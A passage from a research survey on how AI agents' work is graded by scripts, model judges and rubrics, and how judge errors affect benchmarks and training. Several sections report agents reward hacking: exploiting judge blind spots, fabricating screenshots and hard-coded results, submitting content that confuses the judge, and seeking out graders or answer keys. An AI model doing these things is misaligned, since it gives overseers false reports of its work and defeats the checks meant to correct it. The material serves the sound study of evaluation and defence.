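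Other flaws come from tests that cover too little. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics processors, compares the agent's program with a correct one on generated inputs. Zhu and colleagues found that it overstates the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points. In their example, the program should compute ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A test that used only negative numbers would pass a program that always returned zero. WebArena overstates agents' performance by 5.2% because of faults in how it matches text. An agent can score 100% on SWE-Lancer, a software benchmark, without completing any of its tasks.

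One checklist has three requirements for scripts that compare final states. The stored answer should include every state that a successful run could produce, the script should also check parts of the environment that the task didn't involve, and a trivial change shouldn't be enough to pass.

The first two requirements are hard to satisfy together, because a script that allows fewer changes to the environment also rejects more legitimate variation. For the workbook, a script should accept a total in any sensible cell and also detect whether the agent has wiped the neighbouring sheet. It could catch the damage by requiring everything outside column C to stay the same, but it would then reject an agent that added a useful notes column.

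### Code that passes its tests

A script can also work exactly as its author intended and still fail to check much of what the user wants. The research organisation METR has tested this twice by comparing the results of software tests with the judgements of human reviewers.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 issues from two large open-source projects. The agent passed all of the human-written tests 38% of the time. Reviewers examined 15 of its submissions and found none ready to merge, including four that had passed the tests. Of those four, one still had a fault in its core function, all lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and three had formatting or similar problems. METR estimated that fixing a submission that had passed would take 26 minutes on average, about a third of the time a person needed to do the original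 task.

Four submissions is a very small sample, and METR's own staff reviewed them. In a larger second study (METR, 2026), four maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. The agents ran on models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, up to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68% of these. METR divided each model's approval rate by that figure, so 100% means that maintainers approved the model's patches as often as the human ones. On this scale, the approval rate was still about 24 points below the test score on average, and roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

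Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the issue or broke other code, which better tests could have caught. Others were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. A script can enforce some conventions, such as formatting, but it can't easily check whether an explanation is clear or a design will be hard to maintain. The tests rarely rejected valid patches. In a small check of 27 issues, METR found only one where this had happened. That fits how SWE-bench Verified was built, since its developers had screened out the tests most likely to be too strict.

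The study measures first drafts, since the agents couldn't respond to the review as a human contributor would. METR therefore doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of producing acceptable code. Maintainers also worked without the projects' usual automatic checks. Even so, passing the tests was weaker evidence of acceptable code than the benchmark score might suggest.

### Scripts for hard limits and a model for the rest

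Most recent benchmarks of office work combine scripts with model graders. *KnowU-Bench* (2026), which covers phone tasks, uses scripts to check facts such as the recipient of a message, the time of an alarm, or whether the agent went ahead after the user said no. A model grades how well the agent matched the user's preferences and how it communicated. The model's grade counts for more on tasks that depend more on personal preferences.

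But a weighted average can hide a serious failure. The workbook rubric described earlier gives 3 of its 8 points to the requirement that only the finance team receives the budget. An agent that does everything else well but emails the budget to an outside consultant would score 5/8, or 0.625, which looks like a decent attempt. To prevent this, *Cowork-Gym* (2026) treats some requirements as red lines, and breaking one caps the run's score. If the cap were 0.2, this run would score 0.2.

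Scripts are a natural choice for checking red lines when a program can read the relevant field, because a model may never receive that field. Im also tested a model as a gate that approved or rejected each database change before it happened, and the gates didn't significantly reduce forbidden changes. In one run, the gate rejected a legitimate change to an order five times because it found no confirmation of the order's status. The software had cut each message to 800 characters, which removed the status at character 950.

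For the remaining criteria, narrow wording makes a model fairly dependable. *ShellBench* (2026) tests agents on 100 everyday tasks and uses GPT-6.1 Sol to judge 90 of them, because checks for exact strings are often too brittle for free text. Annotators graded 290 decisions without seeing the judge's verdicts. They reached a consensus on 278, and the judge agreed with 250 of those (89.9%). It passed 12 of the 76 criteria that the annotators failed and failed 16 of the 202 that they passed. On safety criteria, the annotators confirmed 81 of the judge's 84 passes but only 10 of its 17 fails, so it seems to have reported violations too readily.

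For the workbook, it makes sense to have scripts check that the total is a formula, the attachment is identical to the saved file, and every recipient belongs to the finance team. A model would judge whether the email reads well and whether an unusual layout still does what the manager asked.

### Writing the checks once

Someone still has to write a script for each task, which may not be worth the trouble for a task that an agent performs only once. An agent can do the writing instead. If it costs $A$ to write the checks for a task and $g$ to apply them to one run, grading $n$ runs costs

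$$\frac{A}{n} + g$$

per run. An expensive, careful author becomes affordable when many agents attempt the same task.

In Veritas, designed by Zhang and colleagues, a coding agent receives the task and its starting environment and writes a checking program before any run takes place. The agent's instructions list exactly what the program will be able to read later, because an agent otherwise tends to write checks for things that won't be available. If a requirement can be checked by comparing the environment before and after the run, that comparison takes priority over anything in the transcript. The agent should also make each check as loose as possible while still distinguishing correct results from incorrect ones.

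Veritas agreed with the official graders more often than seven general-purpose coding harnesses did when all of them used the same model (GLM-5.2) to write the checks. Its kappa was 0.79 on tau2-bench and 0.72 on SWE-bench Verified, but only 0.47 on Terminal-Bench, which has more complicated environments. Missing verdicts counted as errors. Most of the wrong verdicts that the generated programs returned were rejections of correct work.

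Scripts tend to reject correct solutions that take a different approach, and this tendency could be stronger in practice. On SWE-bench Verified, the test cases were the original human patch, an empty patch, and copies of the human patch with one of its added lines removed. None was a correct solution that took a different approach.

In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026), an agent writes a rubric instead of a program. Claude Sonnet 4.5 explores the code repository for up to 30 turns and writes criteria under four headings: whether the edits are limited to what the fix needs, whether they meet the request, whether the agent has cheated (by weakening tests, for example), and whether the code should run as intended. Each criterion has a weight from 1 to 3. GPT-5 then marks every criterion as met or unmet for each patch, and the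 score is the weighted share of criteria that the patch meets. GPT-5 reads only the issue, the rubric and the patch, and doesn't open the repository or run any code.

The team tested this on the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. For each problem, a small model wrote 16 patches, and each grading method chose one. For each of two patch-writing models, the table gives the share of chosen patches that passed the benchmark's hidden tests. The figures for rubrics without repository access are calculated from the losses that Raghavendra and colleagues report.

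| How the method chose a patch | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| Tests written by an agent | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| Similarity to a patch written by an agent | 35.0% | 49.6% |
| One model call predicting correctness | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| Rubric written without repository access | 36.6% | 52.8% |
| Rubric written with repository access | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| Perfect choice | 51.4% | 65.6% |

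Removing access to the repository lowered results by 4.0 points with one patch-writing model and 1.4 points with the other. Each figure has a standard error of about two points, so the smaller drop could be due to chance. With the first model, the rubric without repository access did no better than a single call with no rubric.

In one of the paper's examples, a criterion written without access required the patch to modify the file "that contains HTML generation logic", while the version written with access named the class and the file. GPT-5 can check the second version from the patch alone, but to check the first it has to guess what each file does.

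The quality of the model that wrote the rubrics mattered more than the quality of the model that graded with them. On Qwen3-Coder's patches, the success rate was about 54% with rubrics from the best models and about 43% with rubrics from Qwen3-32B, which is not far above random choice. Replacing GPT-5 with GPT-5-mini as the grader lowered the rate by less than two percentage points.

Tests written by an agent did worse than the rubrics, so a script doesn't always beat a model. Such tests have to run and to separate good patches from bad ones. They also cost more to write, about $0.50 per problem compared with $0.25 for a rubric. Running them was slightly cheaper, at $0.001 per patch compared with $0.003, so tests would be cheaper overall only with more than about a hundred patches per problem.

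The rubrics were sometimes stricter than the hidden tests. In one case, the plotting library Matplotlib crashed because it passed on an empty value where other code needed a real object. The patch returned a dummy box of zero size, which prevented the crash and passed the tests but didn't fix the cause, and it scored low on the rubric. GPT-5 reviewed patches that passed the tests but were rejected under the rubric, and classed 54% of the reasons for rejection as useful. The rest were mostly redundant or too specific, much like the phantom criteria that Rosset and colleagues found. Even the original human patches lost points, often because they made the fix in a different place from the one specified in the rubric.

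The hidden tests determine which patches count as correct, so the comparison gives rubrics no credit for catching faults that the tests miss. But a grader that never runs the code can easily approve a patch that looks right and crashes. Adding the rubric's score to the result of the agent-written tests led to better patch choices than using either alone.

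## What happens when agents are trained or selected by the grader's verdicts?

When developers use a grader's verdicts to choose which runs an agent learns from, a wrongly accepted run becomes an example for the agent to follow. In a benchmark, a wrong verdict shifts the average score slightly.

### How many accepted runs are real successes

The simplest training method uses the judge as a filter. The agent attempts many tasks, and the developer keeps the runs that the judge accepts and trains the next version of the agent to imitate them. The quality of that data is the judge's precision. If a fraction $\pi$ of runs succeed, and the judge has false positive rate $\rho^+$ and false negative rate $\rho^-$, then

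$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi(1-\rho^-)}{\pi(1-\rho^-) + (1-\pi)\rho^+}.$$

Of the staged judges compared earlier, WebJudge accepted 22% of failures and 67% of successes on Rosset and colleagues' internal dataset, while the Universal Verifier accepted 1% of failures and 68% of successes. At these rates, if an agent made 1,000 attempts and 100 succeeded, WebJudge would accept 67 successes and 198 failures, so only 25% of the accepted runs would be correct. The Universal Verifier would accept 68 successes and 9 failures, so 88% would be correct.

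| Share of runs that succeed | Accepted runs that are correct, WebJudge | Accepted runs that are correct, Universal Verifier |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 99% |
| 10% | 25% | 88% |
| 1% | 3% | 41% |

The problem is therefore worst on hard tasks, where developers most need good examples. The 88% is also uncertain, because the 1% rate behind it was estimated from about 59 failed runs. If the true rate were 5%, the accepted set would be 60% correct. With the rates from the second dataset, the two judges' accepted sets would be 20% and 49% correct.

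The judge's precision also limits how often an agent is correct when it makes several attempts and submits one that the judge accepts. Suppose the agent succeeds 10% of the time, makes eight attempts, and picks at random among the accepted ones (or among all eight if there are none). If the judge's errors are independent, the submitted run is correct 24% of the time with WebJudge's rates and 44% with the Universal Verifier's. With more attempts, these figures rise to at most 25% and 88%. Cui and colleagues selected runs in much this way with their interface-probing judge, VAGEN, which did as well with five attempts as the other judges with eight.

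### The successes that disappear

False negatives seem less harmful if the judge rejects successes at random, because a developer can collect more runs to replace the rejected ones. But You et al. warn that a judge that relies only on the supplied material and its own knowledge may penalise valid approaches it doesn't recognise.

Suppose 90 of 100 successful runs take the usual route and 10 take an unusual one, and the judge accepts 72% of the first group and 20% of the second. Its overall recall is 67%, the same as WebJudge's. It accepts about 65 usual runs and 2 unusual ones, so the unusual share falls from 10% to 3%. If the next agent reproduces that mixture and the developer filters again, the share drops below 1%. An agent that sometimes put the workbook's totals on a separate summary sheet would soon stop doing so, even if some managers preferred it.

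Reinforcement learning can make this worse because the agent also learns from rejected runs. In GRPO, the method used in most of the experiments below, the agent attempts the same task several times, and each attempt $i$ gets an advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

where $r_i$ is its reward. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If the judge rejects a correct run and accepts another attempt at the same task, training actively discourages the correct one.

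### Random errors and repeated ones

An inaccurate judge can still teach an agent something. If its errors depend only on whether a run truly succeeded ($r^*=1$) or failed ($r^*=0$), the average reward is

$$E[\tilde{r} \mid r^*] = \rho^+ + (1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-)\,r^*.$$

A success then scores 0.45 higher than a failure on average with WebJudge's rates, and 0.67 higher with the Universal Verifier's. The signal is weak and noisy, but it still favors successes.

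Real judges' mistakes follow patterns. In the OSReward tests by Sun and colleagues, the judges shared a bias towards accepting failed runs in which the agent claimed success. Such a bias makes voting less effective. *ZeroGUI*, an earlier system described in *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), accepts a run only if the judge approves it in each of several queries. If errors were independent, requiring three unanimous votes would cut WebJudge's false positive rate from 22% to 1%, and its recall from 67% to 30%. If the judge makes the same mistake each time, voting removes few false positives. An agent can also learn to trigger a repeated mistake, but not a random one.

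### Agents trained on judges' verdicts

Cui and colleagues trained UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small desktop agent, on 6,000 synthetic tasks, with 16 attempts at each. They repeated the training with rewards from different judges and tested the resulting agents on OSWorld-Verified. The untrained agent succeeded on 22.4% of the tasks, and training with any of the judges improved it. Training with VAGEN's rewards raised the success rate to 34.3%, 3.8 points higher than training with rewards from ProRe, the next-best judge. Both judges probe the environment. VAGEN's lead over ProRe is about 14 of 361 tasks, so it is much less certain than the improvement over the untrained agent.

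Wang, Lu and colleagues ran a similar comparison with a 4-billion-parameter agent, changing only the source of the reward. They trained it on 206 OSWorld tasks that each use one application, then tested it on those tasks and on 74 unseen tasks that each use several applications. The table gives the share of tasks the agent solved at least once in four attempts.

| Source of the reward | All 280 tasks | 74 unseen tasks |
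|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 43.9% | 17.6% |
| ZeroGUI, which reads recorded screenshots | 45.4% | 20.3% |
| Off-the-shelf judge that can request live checks | 45.7% | 20.3% |
| Judge trained to request live checks | 47.1% | 23.0% |

The best reward added nine solved tasks, four of them among the unseen tasks. With differences this small, another round of training could easily change the ranking of the judges.

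The experiment also provides little evidence about inspection, because the judges hardly used it. During the agent's training, the off-the-shelf judge tried to inspect the live environment in 5.7% of cases and the trained judge in 4.3%. The trained judge's reward helps explain this. A correct verdict scored 1.0 without inspection and 0.7 with it, while a wrong verdict scored −0.7 without inspection and −0.3 with it. If the judge has a chance $p$ of being right without inspecting, its expected reward is $1.7p - 0.7$. Even an inspection that always revealed the truth would yield only 0.7, so inspecting can raise the expected reward only when $p$ is below about 82%.

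Training did make the judge less likely to reject successful runs. Its false negative rate was 4.6%, compared with 10.0% for the off-the-shelf judge. It still disagreed with the benchmark's scripts on 18.6% of runs. Because it rarely rejected successful runs, most of these disagreements must have been over runs that it accepted and the scripts marked as failures.

### How training finds a weak spot

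An agent can exploit a judge's flaw only if it sometimes produces the kind of output that triggers it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine the two conditions into a quantity they call exposure:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times \hat{p} \times \text{FPR}.$$

$N$ is the number of responses in each training step, $\hat{p}$ is how often the model produces a given kind of worthless answer, and FPR is how often the judge accepts it. With 256 responses per step, an answer that the model gives 2% of the time and the judge accepts 60% of the time earns about three rewards per step. An answer that the model gives 0.5% of the time earns about one, even if the judge accepts it 90% of the time. The first answer should therefore become common sooner, although the second exposes a worse flaw in the judge.

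Lyu and colleagues tested this in 36 training runs in which a small model solved maths problems and one of seven judges supplied the only reward. A hidden checker recorded which answers were correct. In 12 of the runs, the model learned to exploit the judge. The first kind of worthless answer to become common had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest false positive rate in only six. In some runs, it was later replaced by another kind that the judge accepted more often.

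A more accurate judge was not necessarily harder to exploit. A judge with 97.9% accuracy on ordinary answers was exploited in all three runs on hard problems, while the model it was built from, with 93.3% accuracy, was exploited in only one. The runs used the same starting models for both judges. The more accurate judge was much more likely to accept certain worthless answers that ordinary accuracy tests rarely contain.

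Exploitation occurred only on hard problems because of how GRPO calculates advantage. If only one attempt in a group of eight is accepted, its advantage is about 2.5, whereas if seven are accepted, each gets about 0.35. On a problem the model can rarely solve, a worthless answer that fools the judge is often the only one rewarded. Long agent tasks with low success rates may well have the same weakness.

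But these were short maths answers, and the researchers had first trained the starting models to give worthless answers occasionally. The original model gave such answers in only 19 of 174,760 responses, and when training started from that model, it exploited nothing within 300 steps.

*Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for agents in simulated environments, reports an unintended result of training an agent on the benchmark's own verifier, which includes a model judge. On search tasks, the agent learned to submit content that confused the judge into accepting it. Adding a general check on output style stopped this in later experiments.

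A rubric can be flawed even when the judge applies it correctly. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a panel of three leading models compared a model before and after training with rubric rewards on medical prompts. The panel preferred the trained version on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained version on 78.4% when it didn't. Neither result is a human judgement, but such a large reversal suggests that the rubric left out important aspects of quality.

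*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that when a grade is a sum of points, a model can make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting several easy ones. Training may therefore improve performance on the easy criteria first and leave the critical one unmet.

Developers can watch for such problems during training by having a second judge grade the same work. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) does this every 20 steps with a stronger model from a different family, and tracks how far the training judge's scores rise above the second judge's. If both judges share a blind spot, the gap won't reveal it. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Wang, Hao and colleagues instead plant known biases in the judge, so they can identify when the model being trained starts exploiting them.

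### What the agent can influence

A judge that reads the transcript relies partly on the agent's account of its own work. In Cui and colleagues' tests on the weaker agent's runs, a judge that used screenshots was 86.7% accurate, and a similar judge that also read the agent's text was 85.3% accurate. On Claude Sonnet 4.5's runs, the text helped slightly. Each difference amounts to only a few runs, but the drop on the weaker agent's runs fits the bias in the OSReward tests. An agent trained on the judge's verdicts can learn to write accounts that the judge accepts more often.

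An inspecting judge can check those claims, but the agent also wrote many of the files the judge opens. Text in a document or a code comment becomes part of the judge's input and can influence the verdict much like a closing report. Records that the agent can't edit, such as the mail server's log or the staff directory, are safer evidence.

Judges that inspect the environment accept fewer failed runs than single-call judges, but they still accept some. In live OSWorld tests by Sun and colleagues, a single-call judge accepted 27.9% of failed runs, while their inspecting judge accepted 13.9%. If an agent succeeded on 10% of its runs, then at the recall rates they measured, 23% of the runs accepted by the single-call judge would be actual successes, compared with 36% for the inspecting judge. Neither judge was tested on an agent trained against its verdicts.

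### A judge that looks for cheating

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *WeaveBench*, built a judge that treats shortcuts as a separate question from quality. The benchmark has 114 tasks that require both a graphical desktop and a command line. For each run, the judge starts in a fresh process, breaks every required deliverable into small claims, and opens the files and images to check them. It also follows up suspicious passages in the transcript and looks for nine patterns of cheating that the team had seen in pilot runs, such as fabricated evidence and hard-coded results. If it finds one, it must quote the evidence and be at least 85% confident, and the run then scores zero. Otherwise the score is

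$$s = \min\!\left(\frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8} d_i,\; d_{\text{deliv}}\right).$$

The $d_i$ are ratings of eight aspects of the run, and $d_{\text{deliv}}$ is the correctness of the deliverables. Taking the minimum prevents good marks for effort or efficiency from hiding a bad result.

The team also graded the same runs with a judge that saw only the final deliverables. It passed 53.5% of GPT-5.5's runs, while the full judge passed 33.3%. Across four GPT models, the full judge lowered pass rates by 10.3 to 20.2 points. The full judge had both the transcript and the search for cheating, so the comparison can't separate their effects. The whole drop isn't necessarily inflation either, since a stricter judge may also reject some good runs. A co-author spot-checked the verdicts against the transcripts.

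Instructions alone didn't prevent the cheating. Every agent's prompt prohibited fabricated screenshots and allowed the agent to skip any it couldn't capture, though it would lose some points. Li and colleagues still classed 35% of the failures by three leading models as reward hacking, meaning that the agent pursued the score illegitimately. They recommend scoring honest omissions explicitly, so that an agent earns more by admitting a gap than by submitting a plausible forgery.

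A model's ability to detect cheating may also depend on the size of the work. *EvilGenie* (2025) reports that GPT-5 made one false accusation and had no known misses on unambiguous programming problems, but that other researchers had less success with larger codebases.

### Keeping the grader out of reach

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation seemed mainly motivated to learn how the scoring worked. Developers should therefore assume that a capable agent may look for the grader, and keep the grading code, reference answers and judge where the agent can't read or change them.

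Results from earlier evaluations need the same protection. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes early runs without a sandbox in which agents had file tools and worked in folders that still held the outputs of previous evaluations, so they could read the answer key.

*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) first separates the agent's workspace from the grader's. When the agent stops, the system copies only the expected outputs into a new sandbox and grades them there, so altered tests or software in the agent's workspace can't affect the result. This suits a coding task with a known output file. For office work, copying only the expected outputs could leave out evidence of side effects, such as a deleted file next to the workbook. A judge for such tasks also needs a read-only copy of the wider environment and restrictions like Gandalf's separate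 account.

Isolation can't stop an agent from learning which outputs the judge scores highly, because the agent can learn this from its rewards. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* also describes an automatic prompt optimiser that found which terms its judge scored highly and added them to every answer, which raised the score without improving the content. *WebRL*, a training system for web agents, counters this kind of drift by retraining its judge on the current agent's runs. According to *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents*, keeping a judge reliable under sustained training remains an open problem.

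## How do you test a grader and correct the scores it produces?

To test a judge, a developer needs a set of runs whose correct verdicts people have already established. How the developer builds that set affects what the measured error rates mean.

### Building a labelled test set

The runs should resemble those the judge will grade in practice. For BankerVerifierBench, Dücker and colleagues sampled the tasks at random and took half the runs from Gemini 2.5 Pro and half from GLM-5, so that the labels wouldn't depend on one agent's way of failing. Sanayei and colleagues sampled 100 of 700 assistant episodes, all produced by Claude Opus 4.8, so their error rates may not hold for a different agent.

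A sample of real runs can also contain many easy failures. In AgentRewardBench, 707 of the 1,302 runs hit the step limit, and people labelled 663 of those as failures, according to Rosset and colleagues. Rejecting every run that hit the limit would catch 70% of the failures without reading any runs. A test set therefore needs near misses too, such as those AgentHorizon creates by swapping instructions. Results on these should be reported separately, because a judge will accept more near misses than ordinary failures.

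The annotators should open the files, as the bankers did when they judged each criterion in the original spreadsheets and slides. If the bankers had read only transcripts, they would have missed the same things as a transcript-reading judge, and that judge would have looked more accurate than it was.

When annotators disagree, someone has to settle the label or drop the item. A senior reviewer settled the bankers' disputes and also corrected other labels. Lù and colleagues instead dropped AgentHorizon's 327 disputed successes. Dropping them makes the remaining labels more trustworthy, but it also removes the runs that a judge is probably most likely to reject wrongly, so the judge's false negative rate could be higher in everyday use than on the benchmark.

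Finally, the developer should hold out some tasks while improving the judge. AgentHorizon reserves 162 items for development and uses none of their instruction pairs in the final test. Rosset and colleagues' results show why this matters. They had an AI agent revise the Universal Verifier's prompts and code, keeping changes that raised kappa without raising the false positive rate. One change seemed to help a lot, but rerunning the same version gave a kappa of only 0.64. Kappa varied between 0.64 and 0.71 with identical prompts, so a developer who keeps the best-scoring version will partly be selecting for luck.

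### Repeatable verdicts can still be wrong

You can measure a judge's repeatability without labels by running it twice on the same runs. Repeatability is weak evidence of correctness, though. The tau2-bench judge repeated 98% of its verdicts but passed nearly every forbidden change.

Taking a majority vote over a judge's repeated verdicts makes the result more repeatable but can make it less accurate. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, point out that voting strengthens the judge's existing tendency towards one verdict. If a judge accepts a certain kind of failed run 70% of the time, a majority of three independent votes accepts it 78% of the time.

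Some developers regularly rescore a fixed set of labelled runs to check whether the judge has changed. Li (2026) notes in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* that this check can't reveal errors the judge makes on a new agent's work, because the fixed set contains none of that work.

Plain agreement with human labels can also make a judge look better than it is. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judge models and found that plain agreement was 33 to 41 points higher than chance-corrected agreement. Some models moved as many as 14 places in the ranking between benchmarks, so a developer should test a judge on the kind of work it will grade.

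### How much people agree

The two bankers had a kappa of 0.82. The Browserbase annotators, who judged whether a web agent had completed its task, had a kappa of 0.57 before they saw the Universal Verifier's verdicts and 0.53 afterwards. On whether the agent had acted well, their kappa was between 0.36 and 0.45.

The wording of the question probably explains part of the difference. A banking criterion might require a figure to be within 5% of $102.1 billion. The web annotators had to decide whether a reasonable user would consider the task done, which leaves much more room for opinion. People who agree about everything on the screen can still disagree about whether an answer that gives a conference's location can omit its secondary venue, or whether an agent asked to book through Resy can use OpenTable.

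In the workbook task, the criterion "the email is suitable" would cause similar disagreements. A more specific criterion, "the email names the third quarter and says which workbook is attached", would cause fewer, but it covers less of what the manager cares about.

Li reports a kappa of 0.78 between experts judging the success of web tasks in AgentRewardBench, so wording isn't the whole explanation. Because the annotators, agents and tasks all differed from Browserbase's, 0.57 isn't a general limit for web tasks.

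Annotators who agree can also be wrong, or share a standard that others would reject. Rosset and colleagues had an expert recheck 30 agent runs labelled as successes in AgentRewardBench, and the expert disputed eight of the labels. In one of the disputed runs, the user wanted the item shown with a desktop screenshot, and the agent chose one shown with a phone screenshot.

Disagreement between people limits the score any judge can get, since even a perfect judge would lose points wherever the label was wrong. Rosset and colleagues conclude from the Universal Verifier's kappa of 0.58 that it agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. But against the labels that annotators gave before seeing its verdicts, its kappa was 0.39, well below the 0.57 between annotators.

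### When annotators see the judge's reasoning

The earlier and later labels come from a two-stage study of 106 runs, most of which were judged by two annotators. After practising on ten other runs, the annotators judged each run using the task, the unscored rubric and the recording. Then they saw the judge's verdict and scores and said whether they agreed.

They changed 34 of their outcome verdicts (16.6%), 31 of them from success to failure. Only one of the 34 changes moved away from the judge's verdict. The published error rates imply that the share of runs labelled as successes fell from about 28% to 16%.

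Some of the changes corrected real mistakes. In one run, the agent had to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. It set the filters correctly, and an annotator initially trusted the result. The judge identified a cheaper car in the same filtered list, and the screenshot shows it.

Other changes look more like the annotator adopting the judge's standard of evidence. One agent listed the services available at several UPS locations. The same annotator gave the agent credit because the list sounded plausible, then withdrew it after seeing the judge's comment that no screenshot showed those services. The services may well have been real, so whether the run failed depends on how much proof the user needs.

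The direction of the changes doesn't settle which explanation matters more. Before the annotators saw the judge's verdicts, they passed runs that it failed about five times as often as the reverse, so most changes would be towards failure either way. They didn't simply defer to the judge, since they still passed about six runs that it had failed. On the other hand, if the judge had mostly pointed out undeniable errors, the two annotators should have ended up agreeing much more often. Their agreement rose only from 79.6% to 82.5%. (Kappa fell because successes had become rarer, which makes agreement by chance more likely.)

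I think both effects are present, and the judge's false negative rate on this set is probably between 0.35 (measured with the later labels) and 0.62 (with the earlier ones). A better study would give the disputed runs to a new reviewer, with arguments for both verdicts and no indication of which came from the judge. It could also show some annotators a well-written argument for a wrong verdict and count how many change their minds.

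### How the choice of judge moves a leaderboard

Rosset and colleagues also rescored three web benchmarks with the Universal Verifier. The table gives the success rates of two agents according to each benchmark's own judge and the Universal Verifier's outcome score:

| Benchmark | Fara-7B, own judge | Fara-7B, Universal Verifier | GPT-5, own judge | GPT-5, Universal Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
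| WebVoyager | 74.6% | 37.9% | 90.6% | 71.0% |
| Online-Mind2Web | 32.2% | 15.8% | 62.0% | 48.6% |
| WebTailBench | 39.6% | 23.2% | 62.5% | 39.9% |

Changing the judge halves Fara-7B's score on WebVoyager. GPT-5 stays ahead on all three benchmarks, but its lead grows from 16 to 33 points on WebVoyager and shrinks from 23 to 17 on WebTailBench. The Universal Verifier rejects many successful runs, so the lower scores aren't necessarily more accurate.

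*FORCE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of finance work, found smaller differences when GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers. GPT-5.2 was stricter in 14 of the 18 comparisons with a significant difference. The paper warns against comparing absolute scores from different judges.

### Correcting an observed success rate

If a developer knows a judge's error rates, they can estimate the agent's true success rate. Sensitivity is the share of successes that the judge accepts, and specificity is the share of failures that it rejects. If the true success rate is $\theta$, the judge accepts a share

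$$p = \theta \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-\theta)(1-\text{specificity})$$

of the runs. Solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{p + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}.$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for model judges.

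Suppose a judge accepts 30% of an agent's runs. On Rosset and colleagues' internal dataset, WebJudge had a sensitivity of 0.67 and a specificity of 0.78, so the corrected success rate would be 0.08/0.45, or about 18%. The Universal Verifier had a sensitivity of 0.68 and a specificity of 0.99, so the corrected rate would be 0.29/0.67, or about 43%. An agent that scores 30% with the Universal Verifier could therefore be much better than one that scores 30% with WebJudge, which accepts more failed runs.

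With these error rates, WebJudge overstates the success rate of agents that succeed less than 40% of the time and understates it for better ones. The Universal Verifier understates the rate for nearly every agent. The correction changes only the average. It doesn't show which verdicts are wrong, so it doesn't help a developer choose runs for training.

The correction is also sensitive to errors in the rates. Fara-7B was the agent in both of Rosset and colleagues' labelled sets, so we can use either set to correct its WebVoyager scores. The Universal Verifier's score of 37.9% becomes 55% with the internal set's rates and 49% with Browserbase's. The score of 74.6% from WebVoyager's own judge becomes 95% with the internal set's rates and 52% with Browserbase's. For that judge, the correction divides by only 0.31 or 0.28, which more than triples any error in the numerator.

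### How many labels it takes

The developer has to estimate the error rates from labelled runs, which adds uncertainty. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected rate, where the judge grades $n$ runs and people have labelled $m_0$ failures and $m_1$ successes. With sensitivity $q_1$ and specificity $q_0$, it is

$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}.$$

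The internal dataset has about 59 failures and 81 successes. If each judge accepts 30% of 1,000 new runs, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate, adjusted for small samples, is about 34% to 52% for the Universal Verifier and 0% to 36% for WebJudge. Grading a million runs instead would barely narrow WebJudge's interval, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 140 labels.

At that point, the developer might do better without the judge. Having people label 140 randomly chosen runs by the new agent would give a success rate with a margin of error of about 8 points, which is as good as the corrected Universal Verifier's and far better than WebJudge's. Lee and colleagues' formula implies that a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs more than about 85% on both before its corrected score can be more precise than an estimate from the same number of human labels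 alone. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a dataset of human preferences between chatbot answers, was accurate enough.

A developer can also combine the two sources. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compares the correction with a method called PPI++:

$$\hat\theta = \bar{Y}_{\text{labelled}} + \lambda\,(\hat{p}_{\text{all}} - \hat{p}_{\text{labelled}}).$$

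The estimate starts with the human success rate on the labelled runs and is adjusted if the judge scores those runs differently from the rest. Suppose people pass 40% of the labelled runs, while the judge passes 35% of them but only 30% of all runs. The labelled runs were probably a little easier than average, so with $\lambda = 0.8$ the estimate falls by 0.8 × 5 percentage points, to 36%. The method sets $\lambda$ near zero if the judge is uninformative, so a poor judge has little effect on the estimate. However, the labelled runs have to come from the agent under test.

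### When error rates differ between agents

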